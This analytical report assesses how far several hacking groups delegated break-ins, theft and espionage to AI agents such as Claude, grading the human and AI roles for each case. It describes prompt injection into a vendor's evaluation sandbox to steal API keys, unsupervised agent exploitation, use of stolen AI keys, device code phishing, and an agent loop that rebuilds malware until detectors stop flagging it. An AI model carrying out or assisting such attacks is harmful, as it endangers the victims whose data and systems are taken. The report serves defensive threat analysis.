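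MITRE records that ShinyHunters has used a commercial AI voice service to prepare conversations for particular scenarios. In 2026, a caller trying to deceive someone by phone may be a person, a person with a generated script or a synthetic voice. This report therefore doesn't classify GTG-50014's caller as human or AI.

Extortion appears to rely more on people, though much of the evidence comes from outside Anthropic's report. According to MITRE, ShinyHunters members have called, texted and emailed victims' employees to demand payment in Bitcoin within 72 hours. US investigators suspect a professional ransomware negotiator of helping to run an extortion site that the group used against nearly 100 organisations (Waqas, 2026, *US Ransomware Negotiator Suspected of Helping ShinyHunters Extort Victims*). This is unproven and may have nothing to do with GTG-50014. If it is true, the group found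 an experienced human negotiator useful in the same year that its affiliates were delegating break-ins to AI agents.

In the GTG-50014 cases, the operators posted the technology provider's stolen data on a public website to press for a ransom. Anthropic doesn't say who wrote the demand or chose the amount. It wasn't necessarily a person, since Claude had done both in GTG-2002 a year earlier.

Selling was partly automated. frkoo ran an online shop for stolen payment cards and a searchable service built on French breach data, which included about 400,000 records of telecom customers. Claude did some of the development work on the shop, and conventional software served the buyers. Büyükkaya reports that the leader of ShinyHunters was selling datasets to other criminals for more than $1 million per company. Anthropic says the affiliates graded stolen credentials for resale value, but not whether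 a person or a program did the grading. The attacker behind the thefts from thousands of customers also claimed two bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted.

### Whether cheaper labour makes smaller victims worth attacking

Anthropic argues that autonomy lowers the cost of an attack while leaving the potential payoff about the same, so that victims once not worth the trouble become worth attacking. Shao made this the main lesson of the report for businesses. For a thief who cares only about money, an attack is worth attempting if

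chance of success × payoff > cost.

As an invented example, suppose an attempt to steal from a small company has a 5% chance of earning $20,000, or $1,000 on average. If the attempt takes 40 hours of skilled work at $50 an hour, it costs $2,000 and loses money on average. If agents cut the work to four hours and use $100 of computing, the cost drops to $300 and the average profit is $700. The smallest payoff worth pursuing falls from $40,000 to $6,000.

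So the argument holds in theory. It also explains why such attackers would want many targets. If the framework costs $50,000 to build (also an invented figure), a thief who makes $700 per attempt has to attack 72 companies of this kind to break even.

The cost of having a human negotiate the ransom gives small companies little protection. The thief pays for negotiation only after a successful theft, which in the example happens once in 20 attempts, so it would have to cost more than $14,000 per success to wipe out the $700. The negotiators' limited time protects small companies better. If the group's negotiators can handle ten victims a month and the agents deliver a hundred, they will presumably pick the ten richest. A thief who sells data in bulk, or through a shop like frkoo's, avoids that limit, so small companies with easily sold data have more reason to worry than those whose data is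 valuable only to themselves.

The assumption that payoffs stay the same is more doubtful. If every thief can afford to rob small companies, stolen records become plentiful and their price should fall. At a payoff of $5,000, the attempt in the example is worth $250 on average, less than even the reduced cost.

Past extortion payments suggest that AI's savings on labour change the decision to attack only for victims who would pay far less than a large company. The FBI has linked ShinyHunters to more than 140 breaches and at least $70 million in extortion payments, according to *FBI Links ShinyHunters Arrest to 140 Breaches* (Ticong, 2026). That is about $500,000 per breach, although both totals are minimums and the average doesn't show how many victims paid nothing. In an earlier scheme against the customers of a cloud storage provider, the conspirators received over $2.5 million, according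 to the US Department of Justice's *Canadian man pleads guilty to hacking US cloud storage provider*. Sums like these already justified spending many weeks of human labour on attacking a large company.

The GTG-50014 cases don't really test the claim. Most of the victims Anthropic describes, such as the airline, the energy company and the software providers, don't sound like marginal targets. The nonprofit might be one, but Anthropic doesn't give its size. Anthropic also doesn't publish what any attack cost or how often attempts succeeded. The best support comes from Sekoia, which found that the group's targeting each year has followed whichever method of access was cheapest to exploit at scale. A group that responds to cost in this way would probably respond to cheap agents too.

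Small companies can also lose data even if nobody thought they were worth attacking. If breaking into a provider with 200 customers costs $10,000, the attacker spends $50 per customer (these figures are again invented). Most of that saving comes from reaching many customers through one provider, which attackers could also do in 2025.

### The scorecard for each cluster

The table keeps the two provider breaches apart even though one affiliate may have carried out both.

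| Question | frkoo's app and GitHub searches, and the breaches that followed | Provider breach affecting about 200 customers | Provider breach affecting thousands of customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the targets? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who did the reconnaissance? | Not stated (conventional software searched the apps) | Not stated | Person, with Claude's help |
| Who got in? | Not stated | Not stated | Person, with Claude's help on access tokens |
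| Who took the data? | Not stated | AI given a goal | Person, with tools that Claude helped to build |
| Who reviewed the results? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who used or sold them? | Person (card shop, partly built with Claude) | Not stated | Not stated |

The grade "AI given a goal" is less certain here than for GTG-1002. Anthropic says directly that agents carried out the work, but only its general account of vibe hacking suggests that they also chose the steps. A more generous reader could apply Anthropic's range to this breach too and give the same grade to reconnaissance and getting in. The three "person" grades for the largest breach depend on Anthropic's description of Claude as a helper, and a fuller account might change some of them to "AI directed step by step".

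Thirteen of the eighteen answers are "not stated", compared with one of six for GTG-1002, which Anthropic covered in a separate full report. Anthropic says in general terms that people stay involved in choosing targets and reviewing results, but that doesn't show who did so in any one theft. For all three columns, Anthropic describes no approval by a person and gives no length for an unattended run. The closest figure is the 34 hours.

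## A Russian-speaking extortionist who turned to AI companies (GTG-50020)

GTG-50020 is the best of the five cases for comparing degrees of autonomy, because the same operator used AI agents in two different ways and Anthropic describes each separately. The operator set the scope of the attack for every target in one workflow, while in the other, agents looked for weaknesses in live web applications and exploited them without supervision. Anthropic doesn't say which workflow, if either, the operator used in the attacks that made the case well known.

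### From hotel bookings to AI companies

The operator had earlier broken into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. The operator copied about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it, either as a ransom or from buyers on dark-web forums. That is three to five times the largest of GTG-2002's typical demands. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid or who set the price.

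It also doesn't say what AI did in that theft, so the size of the theft isn't evidence of autonomy. Anthropic describes the operator's parallel agents in a separate passage, which doesn't name a victim or give a date. Shao mentions the agents right after the 26 gigabytes, which could lead a quick reader to conclude that they took the data.

The operator then turned to AI companies, starting with one that Anthropic calls only an AI vendor. The operator planted instructions in the vendor's automated evaluation sandbox, an isolated environment for testing AI systems. This technique, called prompt injection, works because a language model can't reliably tell its owner's instructions from others in the text it reads. The attack gave the operator the credentials stored in the sandbox, including the production API keys that the vendor's live products use for several AI providers.

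The victim's side of this theft was automated too. A human tester might have wondered why a test needed to reveal the company's keys. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* tells partners who run cyber evaluations to keep API keys outside the sandbox by default. The rule isn't about this case, but following it prevents an attacker from taking keys from the sandbox.

With the stolen keys, the operator kept trying to break into the vendor, which suggests that the sandbox hadn't given them all the access they wanted. They attacked unrelated targets at the same time. A later campaign from the same infrastructure attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The operator had found one method that worked and repeated it against each company with small adjustments.

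### Attacking thirty companies is not breaching thirty

Anthropic doesn't say how many of these attacks succeeded. A method that works at one company may fail at the next, and GTG-1002, which also targeted about thirty organisations, got into only a handful. The vendor is the only AI company that Anthropic clearly describes as losing anything to GTG-50020, and it may not be one of the thirty.

Thirty companies in four days is about one every three hours. That would be fast for someone working by hand, but it doesn't show that the operator was absent. If choosing a company and setting the scope of the attack took ten minutes (an invented figure), the operator could have done it for all thirty in five hours.

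The operator's stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. They tried more than a dozen routes to it, and every one failed. Anthropic says the operator never compromised Anthropic's systems. No one outside the company has confirmed this, though Anthropic is in the best position to know.

Anthropic doesn't explain why an extortionist wanted the model, but it does report that other groups have sought restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and programmes that give trusted users early or special access. The operator set the goal of getting the model, whatever the agents did during those four days.

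### Two workflows with different limits

In the operator-scoped workflow, the operator kept a file for each target specifying what to attack. Each file started a group of agents that did reconnaissance and exploitation in parallel. The workflow then retested their findings to see which gave working access, added those to a report and went on to the next target.

Anthropic calls this workflow "human-directed", which fairly describes how it got its targets. But Anthropic doesn't mention any point between the file and the report at which the agents waited for approval. In GTG-1002, the campaign that became famous for its autonomy, operators approved each move from reconnaissance to exploitation. GTG-50020's agents may therefore have had more freedom inside a target than GTG-1002's did.

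How often a person stepped in also depends on when the operator wrote the files, which Anthropic's description doesn't make clear. If the operator wrote thirty in advance, the agents could have worked through them all overnight. If the operator read each report before writing the next file, a person reviewed the campaign thirty times.

The retesting replaces some of the checking that people had to do in GTG-1002. Software can check whether a login works, because the answer is yes or no. Judging whether the account is worth anything to a thief is harder, and Anthropic doesn't say who did that.

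For the unsupervised workflow, the operator used an open-source platform for penetration testing, which normally means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do, but these owners had not given permission. The agents tested a target's web applications without human supervision and collected possible findings and credentials for the operator. They also exploited weaknesses in live systems as they found them.

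So no person had to approve a break-in after the agents found a weakness, because the operator had decided in advance to let them exploit whatever they found. Suppose the agents find a way into a hotel's payment system, which the operator would rather leave alone for now. In the operator-scoped workflow, the operator can leave that system out of the file. In the unsupervised workflow, as Anthropic describes it, the operator might learn about the weakness only after the agents have broken in.

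Anthropic places GTG-50020 at the most autonomous end of its range, which fits the unsupervised workflow better than the one Anthropic calls human-directed. Anthropic says runs at that end lasted "hours or days", but that description covers three groups together, so it doesn't show how long any run by GTG-50020 lasted.

The operator had two more automated schemes. In one, bots opened accounts in bulk on exchanges and marketplaces. In the other, fake verification pages led people through a genuine identity check while the operator captured their logged-in sessions. Both are evidence of automation, which criminals used long before they had AI agents, but Anthropic doesn't describe an agent making choices in either. The second scheme also needed the victim to complete the identity check.

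### Attack frameworks that anyone can download

Anthropic describes the operator-scoped workflow as custom, whereas the unsupervised one ran on a platform that anyone can download. The more autonomous workflow may therefore have taken less work to set up. GTG-1002's operators had to build their own framework, but a year later an attacker could skip much of that work by using one that others had published.

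Anthropic says that several operations in its September report, including GTG-50020 and GTG-50029, ran on public frameworks or on software derived from them. It gives PentAGI as an example of the kind these two used. In late November 2026, Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies named PentAGI, ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and other tools in warnings about automated attacks.

These frameworks are hard to withdraw once they are public. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI in September and discontinued the open-source version two months later because attackers were abusing it. By then, users had made more than 1,300 copies on GitHub, and some independent copies are still available. Many of the people who copied it were presumably defenders or just curious, so the number of copies is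 better evidence of how easy the software is to get than of how many attacks have used it.

The same caution applies to the Swiss agency's finding that the number of AI agents accessible over the internet had almost doubled since October, because it doesn't show how many of them attack anyone. Google's evidence is more direct. In September its analysts saw attackers who were quicker to adopt new tools beginning to move from basic prompting to agents. By the end of October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised companies on dealing with highly automated intrusions that use agent frameworks. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported in November that both state-backed and criminal groups were increasingly adopting these frameworks.

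The Italian agency warned that agents let even loosely organised attackers reach a level that used to depend on the skill of human operators. This supports Anthropic's claim that attackers now need less expertise, but it doesn't show how autonomous a particular attack was. Knowing that an attacker used a public framework doesn't show that either, because the framework can run with or without a person watching. CyberStrikeAI's own description, for example, lists human oversight among its functions.

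### Computing at someone else's expense

The benefits of a stolen AI key that matter most for autonomy are free computing and the ability to hide behind the owner's name.

Agents that work for days use a lot of computing, so an operator who pays for it has a reason to check on them and stop any that are getting nowhere. An operator with a stolen key has much less reason to do this, because someone else pays. The key makes long, wasteful unattended runs affordable, though it doesn't make the agents more capable.

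Fraudulent charges from stolen AI access exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases, according to findings by Google and its security firm Mandiant reported in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026). The victims included banks and other financial companies, retailers, and technology and transport companies in the Americas and Asia Pacific. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost of such attacks in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Brokers also supply stolen keys to resellers, whose customers may only want cheap access to a chatbot, so not all of the fraudulent use is for break-ins.

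The practice is older than the campaigns in the September report. Sysdig, a cloud security company, calls it LLMjacking and says researchers published the first documented cases in mid-2024. Criminals have since begun to sell products built around it. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a tool for sale on a criminal forum that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys. The buyer provides the keys, a budget and a list of targets, and an agent does the testing, so a person still chooses the targets, much as in GTG-50020. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight, a security company that studied the forums, couldn't verify this.

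Anthropic says that once the GTG-50020 operator had a victim's keys, the attack work moved to them automatically. "Automatically" could mean that software made the switch, or just that the operator made it every time. If software did it, the campaign could get more computing power without waiting for a person to provide money or a new account. That would remove a practical reason to involve the operator, although a person would still have set the rule. GTG-50014's affiliates also moved their attacks to a victim's keys, in one case for about three weeks, and GTG-50029 ran for a month entirely on stolen keys.

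A stolen key also makes the operator harder to identify and stop, because the attacker's requests may be mixed with the owner's legitimate ones. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026), attackers with stolen keys get access without registering and are harder for providers to shut out.

The vendor's keys were for several providers, so GTG-50020 could have done part of its work with models whose activity Anthropic can't see. An operator who seems absent from Anthropic's records may have been directing another company's model, or agents running on that model may have done more by themselves than Anthropic knows. Bitsight also found that forum members increasingly discuss models they can download and run on rented servers, where no AI provider keeps records.

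### The scorecard for each workflow

The table grades the two workflows, because Anthropic describes them in much more detail than any single break-in.

| Question | Operator-scoped workflow | Unsupervised workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the targets? | Person (set the scope for each one) | Person (directed the agents at a target's web applications) |
| Who did the reconnaissance? | AI given a goal | AI given a goal |
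| Who got in? | AI given a goal (Anthropic mentions no approval) | AI given a goal (without supervision) |
| Who took the data? | Not stated | AI given a goal (credentials only) |
| Who reviewed the results? | AI given a goal (retesting access); not stated (final review) | Not stated |
| Who used or sold them? | Not stated | Not stated |

The grades for getting in cover only the first access, because Anthropic doesn't describe how either workflow then moved through a victim's network. The retesting grade is based on the assumption that agents did the retesting, since Anthropic presents it as part of the workflow but doesn't explicitly say that agents did it.

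The first three grades are the same in both columns, even though the operator limited the agents more tightly in one workflow than in the other. The grade "AI given a goal" covers both an agent with a detailed file for one target and an agent that may exploit anything it finds in a web application, so the notes in brackets are more informative here than the grades.

The operator chose the overall aim of the attacks on the vendor and the thirty AI companies, but Anthropic doesn't say who drew up the list of companies. Anthropic doesn't answer the other five questions, except to say that the operator used the vendor's stolen keys for further attacks. It also doesn't say how long any unattended run lasted in either workflow. The four-day figure is for the whole campaign against the thirty companies.

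## A lone hacktivist against European political organisations (GTG-50029)

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the companies that provide their online software. The hacktivist published the stolen data and built a search service where people could look up supporters of a political movement by name. Anthropic describes the campaign as the work of one person and mentions no ransom demand or sale of the data.

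Anthropic counts 42 targets and says the hacktivist got inside at least 14 of them. Loupia (2026), in *Un hacker français a utilisé Claude pour pirater des dizaines d’organisations*, gives the same figure, but the headline implies that dozens of break-ins succeeded.

The hacktivist copied an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases. The theft was serious because of the people it exposed. The data included records of party members and donors, payment data, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and students' applications, some of them from minors. The volume isn't evidence of autonomy, since an ordinary 100-megabit connection can carry 26 gigabytes in about 35 minutes.

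### Targets on one political side

Anthropic refers only to "the targeted political movement". Euronews' *L'IA d'Anthropic utilisée pour pirater plusieurs organisations d’extrême droite françaises* (2026) and Loupia identify it as the French far right. The name of the search service, fafsearch, also suggests this, because "faf" is French slang for a far-right activist. Both articles rely on Anthropic's report, so they don't independently confirm the rest of its account.

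The clearest human decision in the campaign is the choice of a political side. The victims share a political cause, and an indiscriminate search like the one frkoo ran in the ShinyHunters case wouldn't produce such a list, so somebody must have chosen the cause first.

Anthropic doesn't say who chose the 42 organisations, or how. The hacktivist could have listed them all, or asked an agent to find organisations linked to the movement. The software providers are the most likely to have been added by an agent, because an attacker may learn which provider a party uses only after reconnaissance has begun.

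### What the subagents did and what Claude helped to build

The hacktivist ran the campaign on stolen API keys, using a framework that managed several subagents. Separate subagents did reconnaissance before and after login. Subagents also read program code for mistakes and checked findings from different AI models.

The checking matters because models' findings include weaknesses that don't exist. In GTG-1002, the suspected Chinese state campaign of 2025, people had to catch these errors. The hacktivist in GTG-50029 used AI for at least part of that work. But a second model can repeat the first one's mistake, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the checks were right or whether the hacktivist reviewed them.

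The hacktivist got in mainly through a flaw in website software that nobody had publicly documented. In a single session, they used Claude to build a test environment and to develop and debug an exploit, which worked on at least four victims' websites. Anthropic writes that no operation in its report depended on an entirely novel technique. That can still be true if the flaw was a new example of a familiar kind.

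Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude or the hacktivist found the flaw. If Claude found it while reading code, AI did the hardest part of the break-in. If the hacktivist found it and brought it to Claude, the session was closer to ordinary programming help. The phrase "one session" also doesn't show how closely the hacktivist directed Claude, since a session can be a hundred short exchanges or one instruction followed by hours of work.

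The hacktivist found a search function open to outsiders on a platform for managing political campaigns and told the agents to work through it. They collected about 140,000 records, some of which included users' political opinions, a kind of data that EU law specially protects. A simple script could have copied the records. An agent would have made more difference in working out how the search function behaved and what to do when it returned errors.

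The hacktivist used different methods in the other break-ins. On one target's server, they installed a hidden backdoor built during the attack. They also captured passwords as people typed them and tampered with a victim's backups, presumably so that restoring the website would let the hacktivist back in. At a media outlet, they planted a script that profiled the browsers of thousands of readers, and used it to look for the logins of editorial staff.

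### A search engine for political opponents

Search engines for stolen data existed in France before fafsearch. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Données de Marine Le Pen exposées*, calls them "lookups" and says they come up repeatedly in the French media. frkoo's searchable service was similar. The hacktivist's version differed in that it was meant to identify people on one political side.

Such a service has to read stolen databases in different formats and convert them to a common form. For example, it has to recognise that two phone numbers are the same when only one includes the country code. It can then link records from different thefts that seem to belong to one person, and it needs rules for ranking results. According to Anthropic, fafsearch had all of this, along with automated tests and packaging that made it easy to install on a server.

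The hacktivist loaded the program with tens of millions of rows, including national health identifiers and data from breaches of the justice system, and added material from their own break-ins. Someone who had given a party only a name and an email address could then have those details linked to a health identifier stolen elsewhere. Anthropic gives no error rate for the program, but errors are dangerous too. If it confuses two people with the same name, it may label someone a supporter of a movement they have never had anything to do with.

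This work is software engineering and data processing, which many companies use Claude for legitimately, and none of it requires breaking into anything. It turned scattered files into something a stranger could use against a named person. That was probably the most harmful thing AI helped to make, and an account of AI's role that covered only the intrusions would leave it out.

But fafsearch is weak evidence of autonomy. Anthropic writes that the whole platform was "created by just one person" and calls it AI-assisted software engineering. This description fits a developer giving Claude one task after another at least as well as it fits an agent working alone. Once the service was online, conventional software could answer the searches without an agent.

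### Minimal human input or a busy operator

Anthropic places GTG-50029 at the most autonomous end of its range, among operations that ran with "minimal human input or supervision". Yet its account describes an active operator who built a scanner for exposed keys, worked on an exploit, installed a backdoor as soon as an opening appeared, and changed methods from victim to victim.

Part of the conflict may come from the wording. Threat reports tend to make "the actor" the subject of every sentence, whoever or whatever did the work. If Anthropic can write that one person created a platform that Claude helped to build, then "the actor built the webshell" (the backdoor) may also mean that Claude wrote all of it, so the wording alone doesn't show that a person did the work by hand.

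The subagents are the best support for the view that the operation ran autonomously. A framework that assigns reconnaissance, code review and checking to different agents can do a lot between two human instructions. The collection of 140,000 records also supports this view, but only for that step, because the hacktivist had already picked the place and the task.

The search for editorial staff suggests that a person was directing Claude. It served a political aim at one victim, and an agent with a general instruction to steal data seems unlikely to have chosen it. The exploit session is weaker evidence of this, because Anthropic describes the hacktivist using Claude to develop the exploit and doesn't describe an agent producing it during an attack.

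The changing methods could point to either a human operator or autonomous agents. A person may have studied each victim and decided what to try, but agents also adapt, as GTG-1002's did when they encountered unfamiliar systems. The backdoor could likewise point to either.

If all 14 known break-ins happened in the month that the campaign ran on stolen keys, there was about one every two days, which is slow enough for one person to have taken part in each. By comparison, GTG-50020 attacked about thirty AI companies in four days.

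The details suggest that the hacktivist directed the campaign closely but left large parts of it to agents. "Minimal human input" may well be accurate for the reconnaissance. For it to describe the whole campaign, agents would have had to choose an organisation from the list, break in and copy the data while the hacktivist was away. Anthropic's general description of its three most autonomous groups includes break-ins and theft with little supervision, but its account of this case doesn't describe agents working that way. Anthropic's activity records might settle the matter. A lone operator has nobody to take over while they sleep, so break-ins that continued around the clock for several days would be good evidence of unattended work.

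Reuters' summary that people were "often" overseers covers the whole report, so it leaves room for a hacktivist who also did hands-on work.

### How much one person can do alone

Anthropic argues that a campaign like this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. The best argument for that is the range of work, because few people have all the skills needed to find weaknesses, write exploits, build a search engine and match millions of records. The amount of material matters too, because a person would need 125 hours to read 15,000 messages at 30 seconds each. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether an agent read the mailbox.

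Anthropic doesn't say what this hacktivist could do before using Claude or how many hours the campaign took. That leaves no baseline for its claim that AI turns "low-level" hacktivists into advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for skilled and patient intruders who often work for states. Someone who was already a good programmer would have gained speed more than ability.

A large theft by one person also doesn't show that agents worked unattended. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes an unidentified Claude user who attacked Mexican government agencies for about a month from December 2025 and took a huge quantity of tax and voter data. According to the Israeli company Gambit Security, the user had the chatbot look for weaknesses, write scripts to exploit them and work out how to automate the theft. That sounds more like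 a person using a very capable assistant than a system running by itself.

GTG-50029 also depended on other people's work. The campaign used a public attack framework or software derived from one, and other people had presumably stolen much of the data in fafsearch. Anthropic gives only one record count for the hacktivist's own thefts, about 140,000, which would be less than 1% of fafsearch even if it held only twenty million rows.

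The hacktivist may not have worked alone. Paquette (2026), *Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d’extrême droite*, an investigation for the French news site L'Informé, appears to concern the same campaign and leaves open whether a hacker or a team was responsible. Anthropic's heading for the case uses the plural "hacktivists", while its text describes a single actor. CyberScoop and Loupia describe someone working alone, but they were summarising Anthropic. If a team was responsible, the case would be weaker evidence of what one person can do, but the division of work between people and AI would be the same.

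Paquette also reports that the attacker used at least one other AI, a Chinese one, to help collect and classify the personal data. This fits Anthropic's description of subagents that checked findings from different models. Anthropic may therefore have seen only part of the work, as with GTG-50020.

### Possible victims

Anthropic doesn't name the organisations that lost data. Paquette says the people targeted included subscribers to the magazine *Frontières*, members of an unnamed far-right party, people from a training institute and users of a discussion forum. *Fuites chez Frontières* (Rahmoune, 2026) reported on the same day that security flaws at the magazine had put the data of tens of thousands of subscribers at risk. *Frontières* may have been the media outlet where the hacktivist profiled readers' browsers, but Anthropic's description would fit other outlets too.

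A shared political theme isn't enough to connect a breach to this campaign. In July 2026 a hacker claimed to have a database on more than a thousand elected officials and candidates of the Rassemblement National, France's main far-right party. *Un hacker revendique le piratage du site du Rassemblement National* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that the party admitted only that someone had compromised a single account. *Le Rassemblement national confirme une cyberattaque et une fuite de données d’adhérents* (Lazzaroni, 2026) reports that in November the party confirmed an attack on a tool it uses to manage memberships, after a hacker had published a file said to contain more than 432,000 records. Both incidents match the hacktivist's politics, but they became public after the spring and many other people might want such data, so neither should be counted among GTG-50029's 14 victims without better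 evidence.

RTL's *Un moteur de recherche en libre accès divulgue des millions de données* (2026) reports that France's digital minister alerted prosecutors in June to a search engine for stolen data. This was probably not fafsearch, because the site was freely accessible and the hacktivist published fafsearch on the dark web.

### The scorecard

| Question | Grade | Where a person came in |
|---|---|---|
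| Who chose the targets? | Person | Chose the political movement; may have had help with the list of organisations |
| Who did the reconnaissance? | AI given a goal | Set up the framework; Anthropic mentions no approvals |
| Who got in? | Person, with Claude's help (website exploit); not stated (other break-ins) | Worked on the exploit with Claude |
| Who took the data? | AI given a goal (about 140,000 records); not stated (the rest) | Told the agents which search function to work through |
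| Who reviewed the results? | AI given a goal (checking technical findings); not stated (stolen data) | Not stated |
| Who used or sold them? | Person | Published the data and the search service, which Claude helped to build |

The grade for getting in is the least certain. A reader who gives more weight to Anthropic's range than to its account of the case would change it to "AI given a goal". Paquette's report makes it likely that AI sorted some of the stolen data, but it doesn't establish how closely a person directed the sorting, so that part of the fifth answer stays "not stated". Anthropic's figure of "hours or days" for runs with little supervision covers GTG-50029 and two other groups, so it gives only a rough idea of how long this hacktivist's agents worked alone. The month on stolen keys refers to the whole campaign.

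## A Russian espionage operation with automated workflows (GTG-20006)

Anthropic reports that in the Russian espionage operation GTG-20006, the jobs that ran without a human operator were mostly upkeep, such as renewing logins and repairing malware that security products had begun to recognise.

### The link to Russian intelligence

Anthropic says its findings are consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US and British governments attribute to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) lists APT29 and Cozy Bear among Midnight Blizzard's other names. The Russian embassy in Washington didn't immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

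Anthropic itself publishes little evidence of a link to the Russian state. One operator, who uses the handle JackPoterz, speaks Russian and has methods and targets that resemble those of Russian state espionage. Speaking Russian proves little, since the extortionist in GTG-50020 did too. The targets are better evidence, because a thief would have little reason to spend days working out which suppliers a drone product depends on.

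JackPoterz was one of the operators, and Anthropic doesn't say how many there were. A team can work in shifts, so round-the-clock activity would be weaker evidence of unattended agents here than for a lone hacktivist.

### Targets and victims

Anthropic counts more than 20 targeted organisations, including ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, but the group was also interested in the Middle East and in maritime agencies in Asia.

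The count of "more than 20" targets includes more than confirmed victims, but it may leave out some organisations whose systems the group examined. Anthropic also reports that the group scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. If all of those counted as targets, "more than 20" would be an oddly low figure.

The list of known intrusions and thefts is shorter:

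- The group took mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental organisation.
- It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components.
- It stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system, meaning the code and tools that programmers need to build on that system.
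- At a North African government technology authority, it took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies.
- It broke into at least three companies that run guest WiFi for hotels.
- It took over WhatsApp accounts and copied conversations in Russian and Ukrainian. At least two former senior Ukrainian officials were among the targets.
- It gained access to live pictures from victims' surveillance cameras.

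If the eight mail victims, the three WiFi companies and the North African authority are all different, the group got into at least 12 organisations. This total doesn't add the drone-component makers, because they may be among the eight. Dividing 12 by 20 wouldn't give a success rate, because "more than 20" has no upper limit and Anthropic doesn't say whether that count includes the WiFi companies.

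The biggest numbers are also weak evidence of what AI did. At the North African authority, the group used stolen credentials to take over the server that managed the organisation's accounts, but Anthropic doesn't say which of those steps Claude carried out.

The accounts of the drone theft differ on Claude's role. Anthropic writes that the group spent several days taking the vision system apart and learned its components, its suppliers and details of an unannounced product. Martin writes that the group used Claude to do this. Martin is probably right, since the work going through Claude is most likely how Anthropic knows what the group learned. But Claude may have worked through the code alone, or it may have spent those days answering an engineer's questions.

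### From target research to stolen files

Anthropic says the group used AI at every stage of its operations. How much of the work AI took over varied a good deal from stage to stage.

AI researched targets by working out which email and remote-access systems organisations used, gathering information from public sources and building lists of targets for phishing (tricking people into giving up access). Anthropic doesn't say whether an operator requested each search or gave an agent a general aim.

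Phishing was the most automated part of gaining access. One set of workflows researched and registered web domains and set up the servers behind them. Other workflows sent the phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Operators built these workflows from skills (stored instructions), so an agent could repeat the whole sequence without having it explained again.

The main technique was device code phishing, which abuses a login method meant for devices that can't show a normal sign-in page. The user normally logs such a device in by typing a short code into a page on another device. In the attack, the code belongs to the attacker's session, so a victim who types it into the genuine Microsoft page logs the attacker in. An agent can prepare everything beforehand, but a person at the victim organisation has to enter the code.

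Microsoft (2026) doesn't consider this trick fundamentally new and says Midnight Blizzard has used it since August 2024. As with the ShinyHunters affiliates, AI mainly supplied labour for a method that already worked.

Once the group was inside a network, Claude ran commands on victims' systems, collected credentials and moved from machine to machine. Anthropic says Claude did this "under the actor's direction", which could mean that an operator chose every command, or chose a machine and left the commands to Claude. Either way, the agents had less freedom than GTG-50020's unsupervised agents, which broke into whatever weak web applications they found.

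AI also extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, which is probably where it saved the most human time. If 200 gigabytes of that was email, at an average of 100 kilobytes per message (both figures are invented), there would be two million messages. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. The real saving would be smaller because spy services have long used keyword searches to avoid reading everything, although those searches find only what somebody thought to look for.

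### Jobs that ran on a timer

Access tokens expire, so reading an embassy's email for months requires renewing them. GTG-20006 used scheduled jobs to do this and to copy files from victims' cloud storage. Anthropic says both kinds of job ran with no human involvement. The group also automated the registration of its own devices with victim organisations, which helped it keep its access.

The evidence of unattended work in the campaign is strongest for these jobs, but they may have needed very little intelligence. Simple scripts can renew a token every hour and copy every new file in a folder. Anthropic includes the jobs in its account of how attackers used AI but doesn't say what a model did in them. The jobs were a modest form of autonomous spying if a model judged which files were worth taking, but Claude may only have helped to write them if they copied everything.

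The scheduled jobs also explain how one campaign can include both closely directed and unattended work. Suppose (these figures are also invented) that an operator spends four hours directing Claude through a break-in at an embassy, and a job then renews the access and copies new files every hour for 30 days. The job runs 720 times unattended. If the operator does the same at eight organisations, there are 5,760 unattended runs, all at targets a person chose.

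Counting actions would therefore make this campaign look almost entirely automatic. The jobs can run for weeks without supervision because they only return to places that a person has already chosen to break into. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they could pick a new victim.

A spy service has good reason to choose its victims itself and automate the upkeep, because an unplanned break-in at the wrong ministry could cause a diplomatic row or alert a more valuable target.

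### The malware-rebuilding loop

Once security companies learn to recognise a piece of malware, attackers normally have to spend time making a new version. GTG-20006 gave that job to agents. Some agents monitored whether security products had begun to flag the group's malware. When a product did, agents modified the malware, rebuilt it and checked the result, repeating this until no product flagged it. The new version then went into use.

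This resembles how Claude Code repairs a program that fails its tests. An agent can work alone for a long time on such a task because it can check each attempt, in this case by seeing whether a security product flags the file. It has no similar way to check whether it chose the right Ukrainian official to spy on.

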